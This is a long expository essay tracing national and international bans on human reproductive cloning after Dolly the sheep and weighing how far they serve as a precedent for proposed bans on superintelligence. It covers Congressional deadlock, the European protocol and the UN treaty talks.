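# National Bans on Human Reproductive Cloning as a Precedent for Banning Superintelligence

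## The cloning bans and the argument drawn from them

Human reproductive cloning means making a child who is a near-exact genetic copy of a living or dead person. There is no reliable report of anyone having done it, but more than thirty countries outlawed it within a few years of February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, Dolly. Some writers on artificial intelligence now point to these pre-emptive bans when they ask whether governments could stop superintelligence before anyone builds it.

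Superintelligence is an AI system that would outperform humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy it. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim that month, which Pinsent Masons attributed to the campaign group ControlAI in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Both bills are unlikely to pass. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government told supporters a ban was not the right approach, and Republicans, who control Congress, have struggled to agree on much milder AI rules.

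### How nuclear transfer works

Nearly every cell in an animal's body carries the same full set of genes. An udder cell differs from a liver cell because different genes are active in it. Before Dolly, biologists did not know whether the nucleus of an adult cell, which holds those genes, could go back to the beginning and direct the growth of a whole animal. Experiments with frogs had got as far as tadpoles. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, answered the question with sheep. Most of them worked at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, the others at PPL Therapeutics, a biotechnology firm. Their technique, nuclear transfer, went like this:

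1. They took cells from the udder of a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe and grew them in a dish. Then, for five days, they cut the serum that feeds such a culture from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The starved cells stopped dividing and went quiet, which the team believed made their genes easier to reset.
2. They collected unfertilised eggs from Scottish Blackface ewes and removed the nucleus from each.
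3. They joined an udder cell to each emptied egg with an electric pulse. The same pulse started the egg developing, a job that normally falls to the sperm.
4. They kept the resulting embryos for six days in the tied-off oviducts of sheep.
5. They moved the embryos that had developed far enough into the wombs of other ewes, between one and three to a ewe.

The team fused 277 udder cells with eggs. They recovered 247 of the fused pairs from the oviducts, and 29 had grown into embryos fit to transfer. They transferred all 29 into 13 ewes. One ewe became pregnant and, after 148 days, gave birth to a 6.6-kilogram lamb on 5 July 1996. The lamb, listed in the paper as 6LL3, became known as Dolly.

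Later accounts often misreport these numbers. Some describe thirteen pregnancies, when thirteen is the number of ewes that received embryos. *Genomic Equivalence and Cloning*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, describes all 277 embryos as transferred to wombs. These errors give a misleading picture of what the same attempt in women would have involved. Most of the failures came in the first six days, before any embryo was transferred to a surrogate, and the single birth took thirteen surrogates, though one success is a poor basis for a rate. Wilmut and colleagues also cloned sheep from fetal and embryonic cells, and across the whole study 62 per cent of the fetuses they saw on ultrasound died before birth, against an estimated 6 per cent after natural mating.

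Dolly was only a near-exact copy of the Finn Dorset ewe because her mitochondria, small structures with a little DNA of their own, came from the Blackface egg. An egg keeps its mitochondria when its nucleus is removed.

### Reproductive cloning and research cloning

The Roslin team wanted better livestock and had no interest in copying people. In their paper, they anticipated flocks bred from proven animals and sheep with altered genes. They had already filed for patents after the birth of Megan and Morag, two earlier lambs cloned from embryo cells, as they recalled in *Cloning for Medicine* (Scientific American, 1998).

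In humans, the technique could serve two purposes. Reproductive cloning is meant to produce a child. Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, means making a cloned embryo for study or for stem cells, with no pregnancy intended. Stem cells can grow into many kinds of tissue, and those from a cloned embryo would carry the genes of the patient who gave the original body cell. Doctors therefore hoped to grow replacement tissue that the patient's body would not reject.

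Cloning for stem-cell research and cloning to produce a child start with the same laboratory work, and an observer with a microscope could not tell them apart at this stage. A researcher removes the nucleus from an egg, fuses the egg with a body cell, activates it and grows the embryo for about five or six days. The embryo is then either taken apart for its stem cells or placed in a womb.

A legislature that wants only to prevent cloned children can forbid transferring a cloned embryo to a womb. The offence is then a single act, done by a doctor to a patient. However, laboratories may lawfully do everything up to that point, so an offender needs only one more step. Banning the creation of cloned embryos closes that gap but also bans the medical research that uses them. Countries chose differently, and the disagreement between the two camps later defeated the attempt at a worldwide treaty.

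The cloned embryo is a precursor, meaning a technique, system or resource that is lawful or useful in itself and is also a step towards the banned thing. The term has carried over into the AI debate, where ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* applies it to computing power, skills such as hacking, and the use of AI systems to do AI research.

### From Dolly to the United Nations declaration

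The main events ran over eight years.

- February 1997: newspapers broke the story on the 23rd, when Dolly was seven months old. The Los Angeles Times, in *Scientists Report Cloning Adult Mammal*, described her as "seemingly perfectly healthy". *Nature* published the scientific paper four days later.
- March 1997: President Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning human beings.
- November 1997: the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the human genome that names reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity.
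- January 1998: European states began to sign a protocol against human cloning, which binds those that join it. In the same month the American physicist Richard Seed became famous for promising to clone a person before anyone could pass a law against it.
- 1998 to 2004: parliaments in many countries passed bans. A few others already had embryo laws that covered cloning.
- 2001: France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning.
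- December 2002: Clonaid, a company with ties to the Raelian UFO religion, announced the birth of a cloned girl and never produced proof.
- March 2005: the UN General Assembly, in a divided vote, adopted a declaration that binds nobody.

### Three claims

"We banned human cloning, so we can ban superintelligence" sounds like one argument. It runs together three claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others:

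- (a) Legislatures can ban a thing before it exists.
- (b) The conditions that allowed this for cloning also hold for superintelligence.
- (c) The bans are the reason why nobody has made a cloned child.

The cloning bans show that legislatures can ban a thing before it exists. One well-documented law is enough to show this, whether or not it ever deterred anybody. This answers the objection that lawyers cannot define, or parliaments forbid, something nobody has built. However, legislators in 1997 were banning the use on humans of a known technique that had already produced a live sheep. The method had been published, and they could name it. No method for building superintelligence has been published.

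Showing that the conditions behind the cloning bans also hold for superintelligence requires evidence from both periods. For both cloning and AI, that evidence needs to cover how widely people find the technology abhorrent, who stands to profit from it, whether states fear falling behind a rival, and how precisely drafters can describe the act to be banned. Someone also has to judge which conditions mattered, because an analogy can hold on five points that made no difference and fail on the one that did.

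The hardest claim to establish is the causal one, that the bans are why no cloned child exists. Good evidence would be someone who had the means and the will to clone a child but gave up because of the law, or a difference in outcomes between countries with and without bans. Cloning may instead have been too difficult, too few people may have wanted a clone, or nobody may have been willing to pay for one. The United States weakens the causal claim, because Congress debated a criminal ban in these years but did not pass one, and no cloned child appeared there either. But that is only one country, and other federal and state rules applied there, so it does not settle the question.

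The cloning statutes are enough to rebut the claim that nobody can outlaw a thing that does not exist. But an advocate who argues that a ban would keep superintelligence from being built must show both that the cloning bans prevented human reproductive cloning and that the two cases are alike. If the first claim fails, the similarity helps her little, since it would explain only why the cloning laws passed so easily.

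### Who has compared cloning with AI

Most people who compare a ban on superintelligence to the cloning bans do so in passing. They list human cloning, usually alongside the genetic alteration of embryos, among the technologies that humanity could have pursued but chose not to. For example, one argument for a hard legal limit on the computation used to train an AI model includes such a list.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued against the tendency among people worried about AI to treat slowing a technology as unheard of. She listed about ten fields, from nuclear energy to vaccine trials, where she guessed that concern about safety or ethics had held back something of real economic value. One entry is "cloning of humans, genetic manipulation of humans". She wrote that countries barely pursue these, even "without explicit coordination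 between those countries", although doing so would make them more competitive.

She offered this as a guess, and on cloning it needs two corrections. The European protocol was explicit coordination, though only among some European states. Her description holds only at the global level, where the UN produced nothing binding. Her remark about competitiveness also fits the genetic manipulation of humans far better than cloning, since a state might gain something from citizens with altered genes, but it is hard to see what it would gain from a copy of a person it already has.

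Grace later describes how people coordinate without any agreement, which is more useful for the cloning question. Almost nobody eats sand, because hardly anyone would benefit from it. Almost nobody wears Victorian dress in the street, even people who find it handsome, because it would now look odd. Human cloning might be like eating sand, in which case restraint required no sacrifice and offers few lessons for a technology that many powerful people want. Alternatively, a norm might have held back people who would otherwise have gone ahead, as with Victorian dress. That would be a more encouraging precedent for AI, though the restraint would be due to the norm and only indirectly to the statutes.

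The political communication scholar Dave Karpf makes the fullest comparison in *the myth of technological inevitability* (2024). Karpf reviewed issues of the technology magazine *Wired* from 1997 to 2002 and found its writers insisting, year after year, that human cloning was coming whatever governments did. Seed wrote in the magazine in 1998 that if he did not clone a human, someone else would. A February 2001 cover story predicted a cloned human within twelve months. The president of Infigen, a company with a claim to an animal cloning patent, told its writer that somebody had surely done it already because it was "too bloody easy". Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and shut down.

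Karpf compares these forecasts to those of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has repeatedly promised that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across the board) is nearly certain and that if his company does not build it, another will. Karpf thinks calling a technology inevitable is a way to shift the argument from whether it will be built to when, so that nobody has to defend it on its merits. He is right that calling cloning inevitable proved nothing, but this does not mean the AI forecasts are wrong. The *Wired* writers could point only to cloned animals and a market that, as the 2001 cover story's author admitted, did not quite exist yet, whereas AI companies have paying customers.

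Karpf's explanation of why no clones were born weakens the claim that the bans prevented them. He hardly mentions criminal law and attributes the outcome to money and university bureaucracy. A team that set out to clone a child in secret would have had to lie to its ethics board and falsify its annual reports, and everyone on it would have risked dismissal for a procedure that took 277 tries in sheep. He argues that private investors would not have replaced public funding, because they stay out of basic research until someone else has paid to remove the uncertainty. If he is right, the same approach would not transfer easily to superintelligence, because private companies already pay for the largest AI models and need no government grant that a president could withhold.

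Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar of AI governance, has collected cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, about 160 by his own count. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) ranges from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet forerunner of the internet, but does not discuss human cloning. Maas does not argue for stopping AI either. In a version posted to an online forum, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* (2022), he added that it was "not yet my view that restraint is warranted".

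Two of his points still apply to cloning. One is that people underestimate how often restraint has happened, because an unbuilt machine leaves few traces and later observers assume it would never have worked. With cloning, people may instead credit the laws with all of the restraint, because dozens of countries have laws on record while the experiments that nobody attempted left none.

Maas names several features that seem to have helped when a country held back on its own: a long development process with nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in control of the technology, and public aversion. He judges all of them absent or weaker in AI. Cloning met strong public aversion, but no single institution controlled it, since by 1998 the method was in every university library, and cloned livestock had commercial uses. Restraint on cloning has therefore held without some of the features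 that Maas thought helpful. Perhaps aversion was enough by itself, or perhaps the restraint was due to something outside his list, such as the difficulty of the procedure.

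## How countries banned human reproductive cloning

Governments reacted to Dolly within days, but most parliaments took years to legislate. Argentina's president issued a decree against human cloning research on 7 March 1997, less than two weeks after newspapers reported Dolly's birth. President Clinton called human cloning "morally unacceptable" and cut off federal money for it. According to *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*, Britain's fertility regulator soon announced that it would require a licence to use the technique and would grant none for treatment. Officials took these steps on their own authority, without a legislative vote.

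Two legal scholars, Pattinson and Caulfield (2004), in *Variations and voids*, surveyed the law in thirty countries, working from the statutes or from English translations where they could get them. Twenty-three of the thirty had national legislation that bore on cloning, and seven had none. Sorting the laws that Pattinson and Caulfield list by date shows how quickly parliaments followed:

| Period | Countries | Number |
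|---|---|---|
| Before Dolly | Spain, Germany, Sweden, Austria, Iceland | 5 |
| 1997 and 1998 | Denmark, Mexico, Peru, Switzerland, Israel | 5 |
| 1999 to 2001 | Finland, United Kingdom | 2 |
| 2002 | Australia, Greece, Netherlands, New Zealand, Russia | 5 |
| 2003 and 2004 | Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Norway, South Korea | 6 |

Of the eighteen countries that legislated after Dolly, only seven had a law by the end of 2001, nearly five years later. The sample has flaws. It records the law in force in 2004, which sometimes replaced an older one. France, for instance, already had a 1994 bioethics law that a court might have stretched to cover cloning. The sample of thirty countries also leaves out Japan, which legislated in 2000. But it could only include countries whose rules the two scholars could find, and most of the world had no law on cloning.

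People disagree about what pushed the slower countries to act. Henry Greely, who directs a centre for law and the biosciences at Stanford, writes in *'A real mystery'* (2020) that countries with bans generally had them before various groups announced in the early 2000s that they would clone people. The laws in *Variations and voids* support him only weakly, since twelve of the twenty-three date from before 2002 and eleven from 2002 or later. *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (2021), a comparison of Latin America, Asia and Africa, says that both Dolly and the would-be cloners, including the Raelians and the Italian doctor Severino Antinori, prompted governments to act. Both accounts could be right about different countries. But Clonaid's claim of a birth came too late to explain the laws of 2002, since the Australian and Greek parliaments had already passed theirs.

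### Laws older than Dolly

The earliest bans grew out of debates about in vitro fertilisation (IVF). IVF gave laboratories human embryos to work on, and legislators in several European countries set rules for what researchers could do with them. Some of these laws included a clause on cloning.

The German clause was the most far-reaching. Section 6 of the Embryo Protection Act of December 1990 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to cause a human embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus, or a person living or dead. Spain had banned cloning two years earlier in a law on assisted reproduction, and later added a cloning offence to its criminal code. Iceland's parliament banned it in May 1996, weeks before Dolly the sheep was born and nine months before her birth was announced, with a maximum penalty of three months in prison.

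Germany's 1990 law is a better precedent for a ban on superintelligence than any cloning ban passed after Dolly, because German legislators outlawed copying adults and the dead before there was a proven technique for doing so. But the ban was one section of a statute about something else, and passing it probably did them little political harm.

Sweden's 1991 law and Austria's 1992 law did not mention cloning, but Pattinson and Caulfield treat them as implicit bans because both restricted what anyone could do with fertilised eggs. Nuclear transfer uses an unfertilised egg, so the laws would cover it only if a court interpreted them broadly. The Swedish parliament later passed an explicit ban, which took effect in April 2005. Britain closed a similar gap in its 1990 embryo law with an emergency act in 2001, after a pro-life group won a court case over it.

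### The first six years after Dolly

The parliaments that acted fastest mostly put their cloning bans into bills on wider subjects. Denmark's ban of June 1997 is a section in an act on fertility treatment. Peru's, from July 1997, is one article of a general health law, and Georgia and Hungary included bans in their own health laws that December. A national health law usually takes more than four months to draft, so these bills were probably already under way when the news of Dolly the sheep broke, and adding a sentence about cloning was easy. Peru added a prison term of six to eight years only in January 2002.

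Separate cloning laws generally took longer. Israel passed one in December 1998, Japan in November 2000, Russia in spring 2002 and Australia in December 2002. Japan's law made it a crime to put a cloned human embryo, or any of several kinds of human-animal embryo, into the womb of a woman or an animal.

Australia's parliament banned all human cloning in 2002, whatever the purpose, according to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*. In December 2006, it allowed scientists to make cloned embryos for research under licence, but kept the fifteen-year prison term for putting one into a womb.

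Sweden also permitted research cloning in the 2005 amendment that explicitly banned reproductive cloning. In 2007, Spain's parliament approved a law that let researchers use nuclear transfer to obtain stem cells. Within a few years, legislators in all three countries relaxed or clarified the rules on research cloning, a precursor to reproductive cloning, because patients and scientists wanted its potential benefits, but they kept the ban on cloned children.

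### The later laws

Including a cloning ban in a wider bill could also delay it. A Canadian royal commission called for a ban on reproductive cloning in 1993, but Canada did not have one until March 2004. The ban was part of the Assisted Human Reproduction Act, which also covered matters such as surrogacy and payment for eggs and sperm. France revised its bioethics law the same year. It made reproductive cloning a "crime against the human species", a new category of offence, and set the highest known penalty for it in any country.

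South Korea's law took effect in January 2005. Scientists there had announced in February 2004 that they had cloned human embryos and extracted stem cells from them, a claim that proved fraudulent. As worded, the law makes it a crime to transfer a cloned embryo to a womb, to continue the resulting pregnancy or to give birth, so the woman would be an offender as well as the doctor.

China's health ministry prohibited reproductive cloning in regulations of August 2003, which allowed research cloning. A criminal penalty came only in March 2021, when an amendment to the criminal law took effect. It covers anyone who puts a cloned or gene-edited human embryo into a person or an animal, if the circumstances are serious. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui's 2018 announcement that gene-edited babies had been born probably prompted the amendment, and cloning seems to have been included alongside gene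 editing.

### What the laws forbid and how they punish it

The terms below come mainly from UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008), whose annex lists national laws and what they punish. They show the law in 2008, with later changes included for Israel, Russia and China. "Transfer" means putting the embryo into a womb or, in some laws, anywhere in a human or animal body.

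| Country and date | Forbidden act | Longest prison term | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1990 | Making an embryo genetically identical to another embryo, a fetus or a person | 5 years | None |
| Iceland, 1996 | Cloning, undefined | 3 months | None |
| Israel, 1998 | Intervening in human cells in order to clone a person | Prison, length not listed | Currently May 2028 |
| Japan, 2000 | Transfer of a cloned embryo | 10 years | None |
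| Russia, 2002 | Reproductive cloning; import and export of clones | Not listed | 2007; renewed without limit in 2010 |
| Netherlands, 2002 | Procedures aimed at the birth of genetically identical people | 1 year | None |
| Australia, 2002 | Transfer of a cloned embryo | 15 years | None |
| Belgium, 2003 | Reproductive cloning | 5 years | None |
| Norway, 2003 | Making a human embryo by cloning | 3 months | None |
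| Canada, 2004 | Making a human clone by any technique | 10 years | None |
| France, 2004 | Reproductive cloning | 30 years | None |
| South Korea, 2005 | Transfer, continuing the pregnancy, giving birth | 10 years | None |
| China, 2021 | Transfer of a cloned embryo, in serious cases | 7 years | None |

Penalties for cloning vary widely. A French court could fine an offender 7.5 million euros. Kosovo has no specific penalty, and UNESCO's researchers suggested that a court there would treat cloning as a breach of medical ethics, with a fine of 500 to 1,000 euros. In Belgium, an offender also faces a five-year ban on medical practice or research, which might deter a fertility doctor more than the fine.

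The bans also fall into two main groups according to the act they punish. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore punish transferring a cloned embryo into a womb, with up to ten years in prison under Singapore's 2004 law. These countries wanted to leave room for research cloning, either from the start or later on. Germany, Norway and Canada punish creating the cloned embryo.

Countries that agreed about reproductive cloning could have very different laws on research cloning. Pattinson and Caulfield found that seventeen of the thirty countries they studied did not permit research cloning, while the other thirteen did or might. Only Belgium and Britain had deliberately legislated to allow it. In Finland, Greece, Israel, Russia and Sweden, it seemed to be legal only because the statutes did not cover it. They wrote their article partly to correct a Canadian senator who had told a committee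 that the "immense majority" of countries with recent laws banned both kinds of cloning.

They found no country, however, whose laws or guidelines permitted reproductive cloning. Every country they examined had either forbidden it or had no rules on it, and they expected a country without rules to act quickly if anybody tried it.

### Bans that expire

Three countries, including Israel and New Zealand, set a time limit on their bans. Israel's law of December 1998 ran for five years. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, extended it in March 2004 to 2009, and the latest extension, from 2024, lasts until 31 May 2028. The ban has lasted for more than 25 years, but legislators have to reconsider it every few years. New Zealand's parliament passed a time-limited law in 2002 and replaced it two years later with a permanent one that carries up to five years in prison.

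Russia's five-year moratorium on human cloning began in 2002 and lapsed in 2007, and the government did not put a new law in place until March 2010. Russia had plenty of capable biologists, but nobody is known to have taken advantage of the almost three years without a ban.

Legislators can support a temporary ban for different reasons. Pattinson and Caulfield point out that one may vote for it because cloning is unsafe for now, while another may think cloning is acceptable and see a temporary ban as the smoothest way to get it allowed. The statute looks the same in both cases. Anyone who proposes a moratorium on superintelligence can expect the same mixture of supporters, who may stay united only until the first renewal.

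### Counting the bans

Published counts of national bans range from about twenty to nearly sixty, partly because more countries passed bans over time and partly because people define a ban differently.

- **2004:** UNESCO counted 21 countries with an explicit legal ban and eight more that read their existing laws as banning it. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported these figures and noted that they came to fewer than 30 of the world's 191 states.
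- **2005:** The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* claims that over thirty countries had banned "all forms" of human cloning by this point. This is hard to square with Pattinson and Caulfield, who could find only seventeen countries that did not permit research cloning. The journal's editors want a total ban, and they may have taken a count of bans on cloned children for a count of bans on both.
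- **2007:** the United Nations University, a UN research body, put the number at more than 50, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*.
- **2008:** UNESCO's annex had 57 entries.
- **Undated:** the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* gives about 46, which its staff describe as less than a quarter of all countries. The Center is an American campaign group.

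The 2008 list appears to be the newest one with a stated method. UNESCO's researchers aimed to count only laws. They excluded professional guidelines, patent rules and general guarantees of human dignity, even where a government regarded these as forbidding cloning. India is missing because its medical research council prohibits cloning a person only in guidelines.

About 42 of the list's 57 entries rest on a statute that bans cloning people or something very close to it, though two of these are for Hong Kong, which is part of China, and Kosovo, whose statehood is disputed. Four are presidential, ministerial or government rules: Argentina's decree, an Egyptian ministerial order, a Turkish regulation on IVF centres and a Vietnamese decree. Cyprus has a ban only because it joined the European protocol. In Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Ireland, the ban is inferred from a constitution, a court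 ruling or a fertility law. Mexico's entry is the criminal code of its capital. The other five are not national bans on reproductive cloning: Russia's had expired, the United Arab Emirates had only a draft, the United States had only state laws, and Bulgaria and Poland had rules on embryos but no listed provision on reproductive cloning.

The same document can therefore give a count of about 42 or a count in the fifties. UNESCO's researchers advised readers to add Bulgaria, Croatia, Moldova and Romania, which had joined the protocol. With these four, the decrees and Cyprus, the total is 51, close to the United Nations University's figure. Adding the implicit bans and Mexico's ban brings it to 56. Since then, Poland has passed a law against cloning (in 2015), Russia has restored its ban and China has made cloning a crime, so the current number is probably a little higher. Even on the most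 generous count, well over half of the world's states have no ban.

A country can also move between categories without changing its laws. Pattinson and Caulfield list Mexico as having banned cloning in a health law of May 1997, whereas UNESCO's researchers found a health law of 1984 that Mexican lawyers interpret as a ban. Ireland had no cloning statute, but its constitution protected "the unborn". An Irish court held in 2006 that this did not cover frozen embryos, and the case went to appeal, so a judgment about IVF could change whether Ireland counted as having banned cloning.

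Slovakia's ban is in a health law of 1994, but legislators must have added it after Dolly, because the paragraph on cloning repeats the wording of the European protocol of 1998. *The Evolution of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction* describes the ban as very severe, with up to eight years in custody.

### The European protocol

International bodies moved faster than most parliaments. UNESCO's member states adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights nine months after the news about Dolly. Under Article 11, reproductive cloning "shall not be permitted". The UN General Assembly endorsed the declaration in December 1998. The World Health Organization's members passed resolutions against cloning people in 1997 and 1998, and the second urged states to take legal steps. None of these measures was legally binding, although Buenos Aires later adopted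 the UNESCO declaration as a guide for its own rules on genetic research.

The first binding international ban came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union and has many more members. Its convention on human rights and biomedicine, which opened for signature in April 1997, did not mention cloning. The Council added the ban in its *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), which opened for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998, less than a year after the news about Dolly, and came into force in 2001.

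The first article of the Council of Europe's 1998 protocol on human cloning prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The drafters defined "genetically identical" as having the same nuclear genes. The ban therefore covers the method used to create Dolly the sheep, even though a clone made that way gets its mitochondria from the egg. The drafters did not define "human being", which left each state to decide whether the ban covered cloned embryos in a laboratory. When the Dutch government signed, it added a statement that "human being" meant only a person who had been born, because it wanted to keep research possible.

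The protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and many did not. UNESCO listed 17 ratifications by 2008. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) reports that 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified it by 2017. Denmark signed on the first day, but the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* shows no Danish ratification. States are still joining the parent convention, most recently Armenia in October 2025 (Council of Europe, *Chart of signatures and ratifications*, 2025), but joining it does not commit them to the protocol on cloning.

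Britain never signed even the convention, because the convention forbids making embryos for research, which Britain allows under licence. Germany did not sign either, because critics there thought the convention protected people too weakly. Both countries have their own laws against cloned children, so this made little difference to cloning there, but it left two of the continent's leading countries in biology outside Europe's only binding treaty on cloning. The Council also invited non-European countries that had helped write the convention, including the United States, Canada and Australia, to sign it, but none had done so by 2004.

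The protocol had most effect in countries that had not legislated. Portugal had ratified the protocol but had no cloning law until 2006, and Cyprus never passed a separate law. Slovakia copied the protocol's wording into its own law. Pattinson and Caulfield note that neither the convention nor the protocol provides sanctions, so a state that joins still needs its own criminal law to imprison offenders. The European Union later banned reproductive cloning in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, but Langlois notes that the charter applies only where EU law does.

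A small group of states with similar views can evidently write a binding ban in under a year if the ban is short and leaves the difficult word undefined. Getting the rest of the world to join was much harder, and France and Germany raised the issue at the United Nations in 2001.

### How the United States failed to pass a ban

No federal law in the United States prohibits cloning a person, although President Clinton asked Congress for a ban, members of both parties introduced bills, and the House of Representatives voted for a ban twice.

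Clinton's order of March 1997 covered only federal money, so it did not bind private clinics. It also changed little for federally funded laboratories, because Congress had already stopped federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos in a 1996 amendment to a spending law. Clinton also gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of experts, ninety days to advise him. In June 1997, the commission recommended a federal law against creating a child by nuclear transfer, whoever paid for it. The law would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. The commissioners agreed that cloning a child was too dangerous to attempt, but they disagreed on whether it would still be wrong if it became safe. The expiry date would have forced Congress to reconsider the ban when more was known about the risks.

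The first bills show how far apart their sponsors were. The New Atlantis describes three of them:

- Vernon Ehlers, a Republican, introduced his bill in the House within days of the news about Dolly. It would have banned the use of a human body cell to produce a clone, with a civil penalty of up to $5,000.
- Ben Nighthorse Campbell, a Republican senator, proposed in January 1998 to ban human cloning for any purpose, research included. The maximum penalty was also $5,000.
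- Dianne Feinstein, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill days after Campbell's. It would have banned only transfer to a womb, with a fine of $1 million. She explicitly protected research cloning and included an expiry date, ten years on.

None of the three came to a vote. In the same year, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, tried to fill the gap with a letter asserting that existing law already gave it authority over cloning. The agency said that anyone who wanted to clone a person would have to apply for permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. It sent the letter only to the boards that approve research at universities and hospitals, and did not follow up. Because its claim rested entirely on safety, the agency would have had no obvious grounds to refuse if the procedure became safe.

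In July 2001, the US House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 for a bill by Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, to ban the creation of any cloned human embryo. Sixty-three Democrats supported it and nineteen Republicans opposed it. Sam Brownback, a Republican senator, sponsored a matching bill, but it never reached the Senate floor. The House passed Weldon's bill again in 2003, and the Senate again took no action.

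Disagreement over research cloning blocked a federal ban. A group of senators, mostly Democrats but including the conservative Republican Orrin Hatch, wanted to ban cloning to produce children but let scientists clone embryos for research. Their opponents called this "clone and kill" because researchers could create embryos that no one could legally bring to birth. For people who regard an embryo as a human being, a law that required its destruction was worse than no law. Supporters of research cloning also preferred no law to Weldon's bill, because without a federal ban, privately funded laboratories could continue their work. Each side could block the other's bill, so neither became law.

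In 2001, Brian Kerns, a Republican congressman from Indiana, proposed a compromise that would have banned cloning by anyone who intended to put the resulting embryo into a womb. His bill neither protected research nor required anyone to destroy an embryo. Neither side took it up, perhaps because it left the moral status of embryos out of the law. In 2007, the House rejected a narrow ban proposed by Diana DeGette, a Democrat, by 213 votes to 204.

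Congress failed to ban human reproductive cloning, which almost none of its members defended, because they could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. A ban on superintelligence could easily stall in the same way. Members who would all vote to ban superintelligence might split over the large training runs that could lead to it, because the same runs produce systems that hospitals and businesses want. Deadlock in Congress would also matter more for superintelligence, because many of the companies closest to building it are American, whereas biologists in many countries could attempt cloning.

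Some US states passed their own bans. In 2008, UNESCO's researchers counted thirteen states with an explicit ban on reproductive cloning. Some years later, The New Atlantis counted seventeen. Seven of these (Arizona, Arkansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia) ban all human cloning, while the other ten, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, ban only cloning to produce a child. Louisiana let its ban expire. More than half of the states have no cloning law.

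The two lists differ slightly, for the same reason the national counts do. UNESCO's researchers include Indiana among the states with a ban, while The New Atlantis lists it only as refusing public money. Virginia's law does not define "human being," so it is unclear whether it covers embryos.

Oregon has no law on human cloning. In 2013, researchers there became the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos, and no federal or state statute would have made it a crime for them to put one of those embryos into a womb.

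## How the United Nations went from a treaty proposal to a non-binding declaration

In August 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations General Assembly to consider an international convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings, a treaty that would bind the states that joined it. The Assembly ended its work in March 2005 with a non-binding declaration instead. Delegates agreed throughout that no one should clone a child, but they could not agree on whether a treaty should also cover cloned embryos in laboratories.

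### The French and German proposal

France and Germany wanted to ban reproductive cloning first and leave research cloning for later. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, they thought that a wider ban could never win enough support, and that a narrow treaty would be useful in itself and give states a structure for dealing with harder questions in genetics. They had no cloning research to protect, since both already banned it at home, and their treaty would have let any other country do the same.

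In December 2001, the Assembly set up an ad hoc committee, open to every member state. According to the official chronology in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, the committee was to work out a mandate, meaning instructions on what the treaty should cover, and negotiations on the treaty would start only after the Assembly adopted it. States therefore had to settle the scope of the ban first, and they never got past that stage.

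The committee met for a week from 25 February 2002 and spent the first day with five experts on genetics and bioethics. By October, its chairman, Peter Tomka of Slovakia, could report "firm opposition" to reproductive cloning and general agreement on banning it, according to a United Nations press release. But delegates still disagreed about the scope of the ban.

By early 2002, the United States opposed the narrow treaty and was lobbying other delegations to do the same. By that autumn, about forty countries wanted the treaty to cover research cloning as well. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (2006), by Mahnoush Arsanjani, who worked in the UN's legal office, lists ten states that sponsored the original resolution and later opposed its approach, including Italy, Spain, Portugal, Nigeria and Uganda. In November 2002, the Assembly postponed the matter for a year.

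### Two drafts and a margin of one vote

By autumn 2003, delegates were considering two rival drafts. Both were instructions for negotiators, though Costa Rica had also submitted the full text of a convention in April.

Costa Rica's draft would have started talks on a treaty against all human cloning and encouraged states to prohibit any research on cloning human beings in the meantime. It had 45 sponsors when the working group met, including the United States, Italy, Spain and many small states in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that it would have led to a tougher ban than anything in American law. The US Senate had not passed the ban that the Bush administration was seeking internationally.

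Belgium's draft would have obliged states to ban reproductive cloning and to control other forms of human cloning through a ban, a moratorium or regulation, as each state chose. Its fourteen sponsors included Britain, China, Japan, Brazil and Sweden. According to Arsanjani, Britain had already made a concession, because it had first wanted to leave the regulation of stem-cell research entirely to domestic law.

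Neither France nor Germany was among the fourteen. Early in 2003, the German parliament had told the government to change its position. Members from the Greens, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats objected that Germany, which had the strictest embryo law in the world, was promoting a treaty that seemed to tolerate research cloning.

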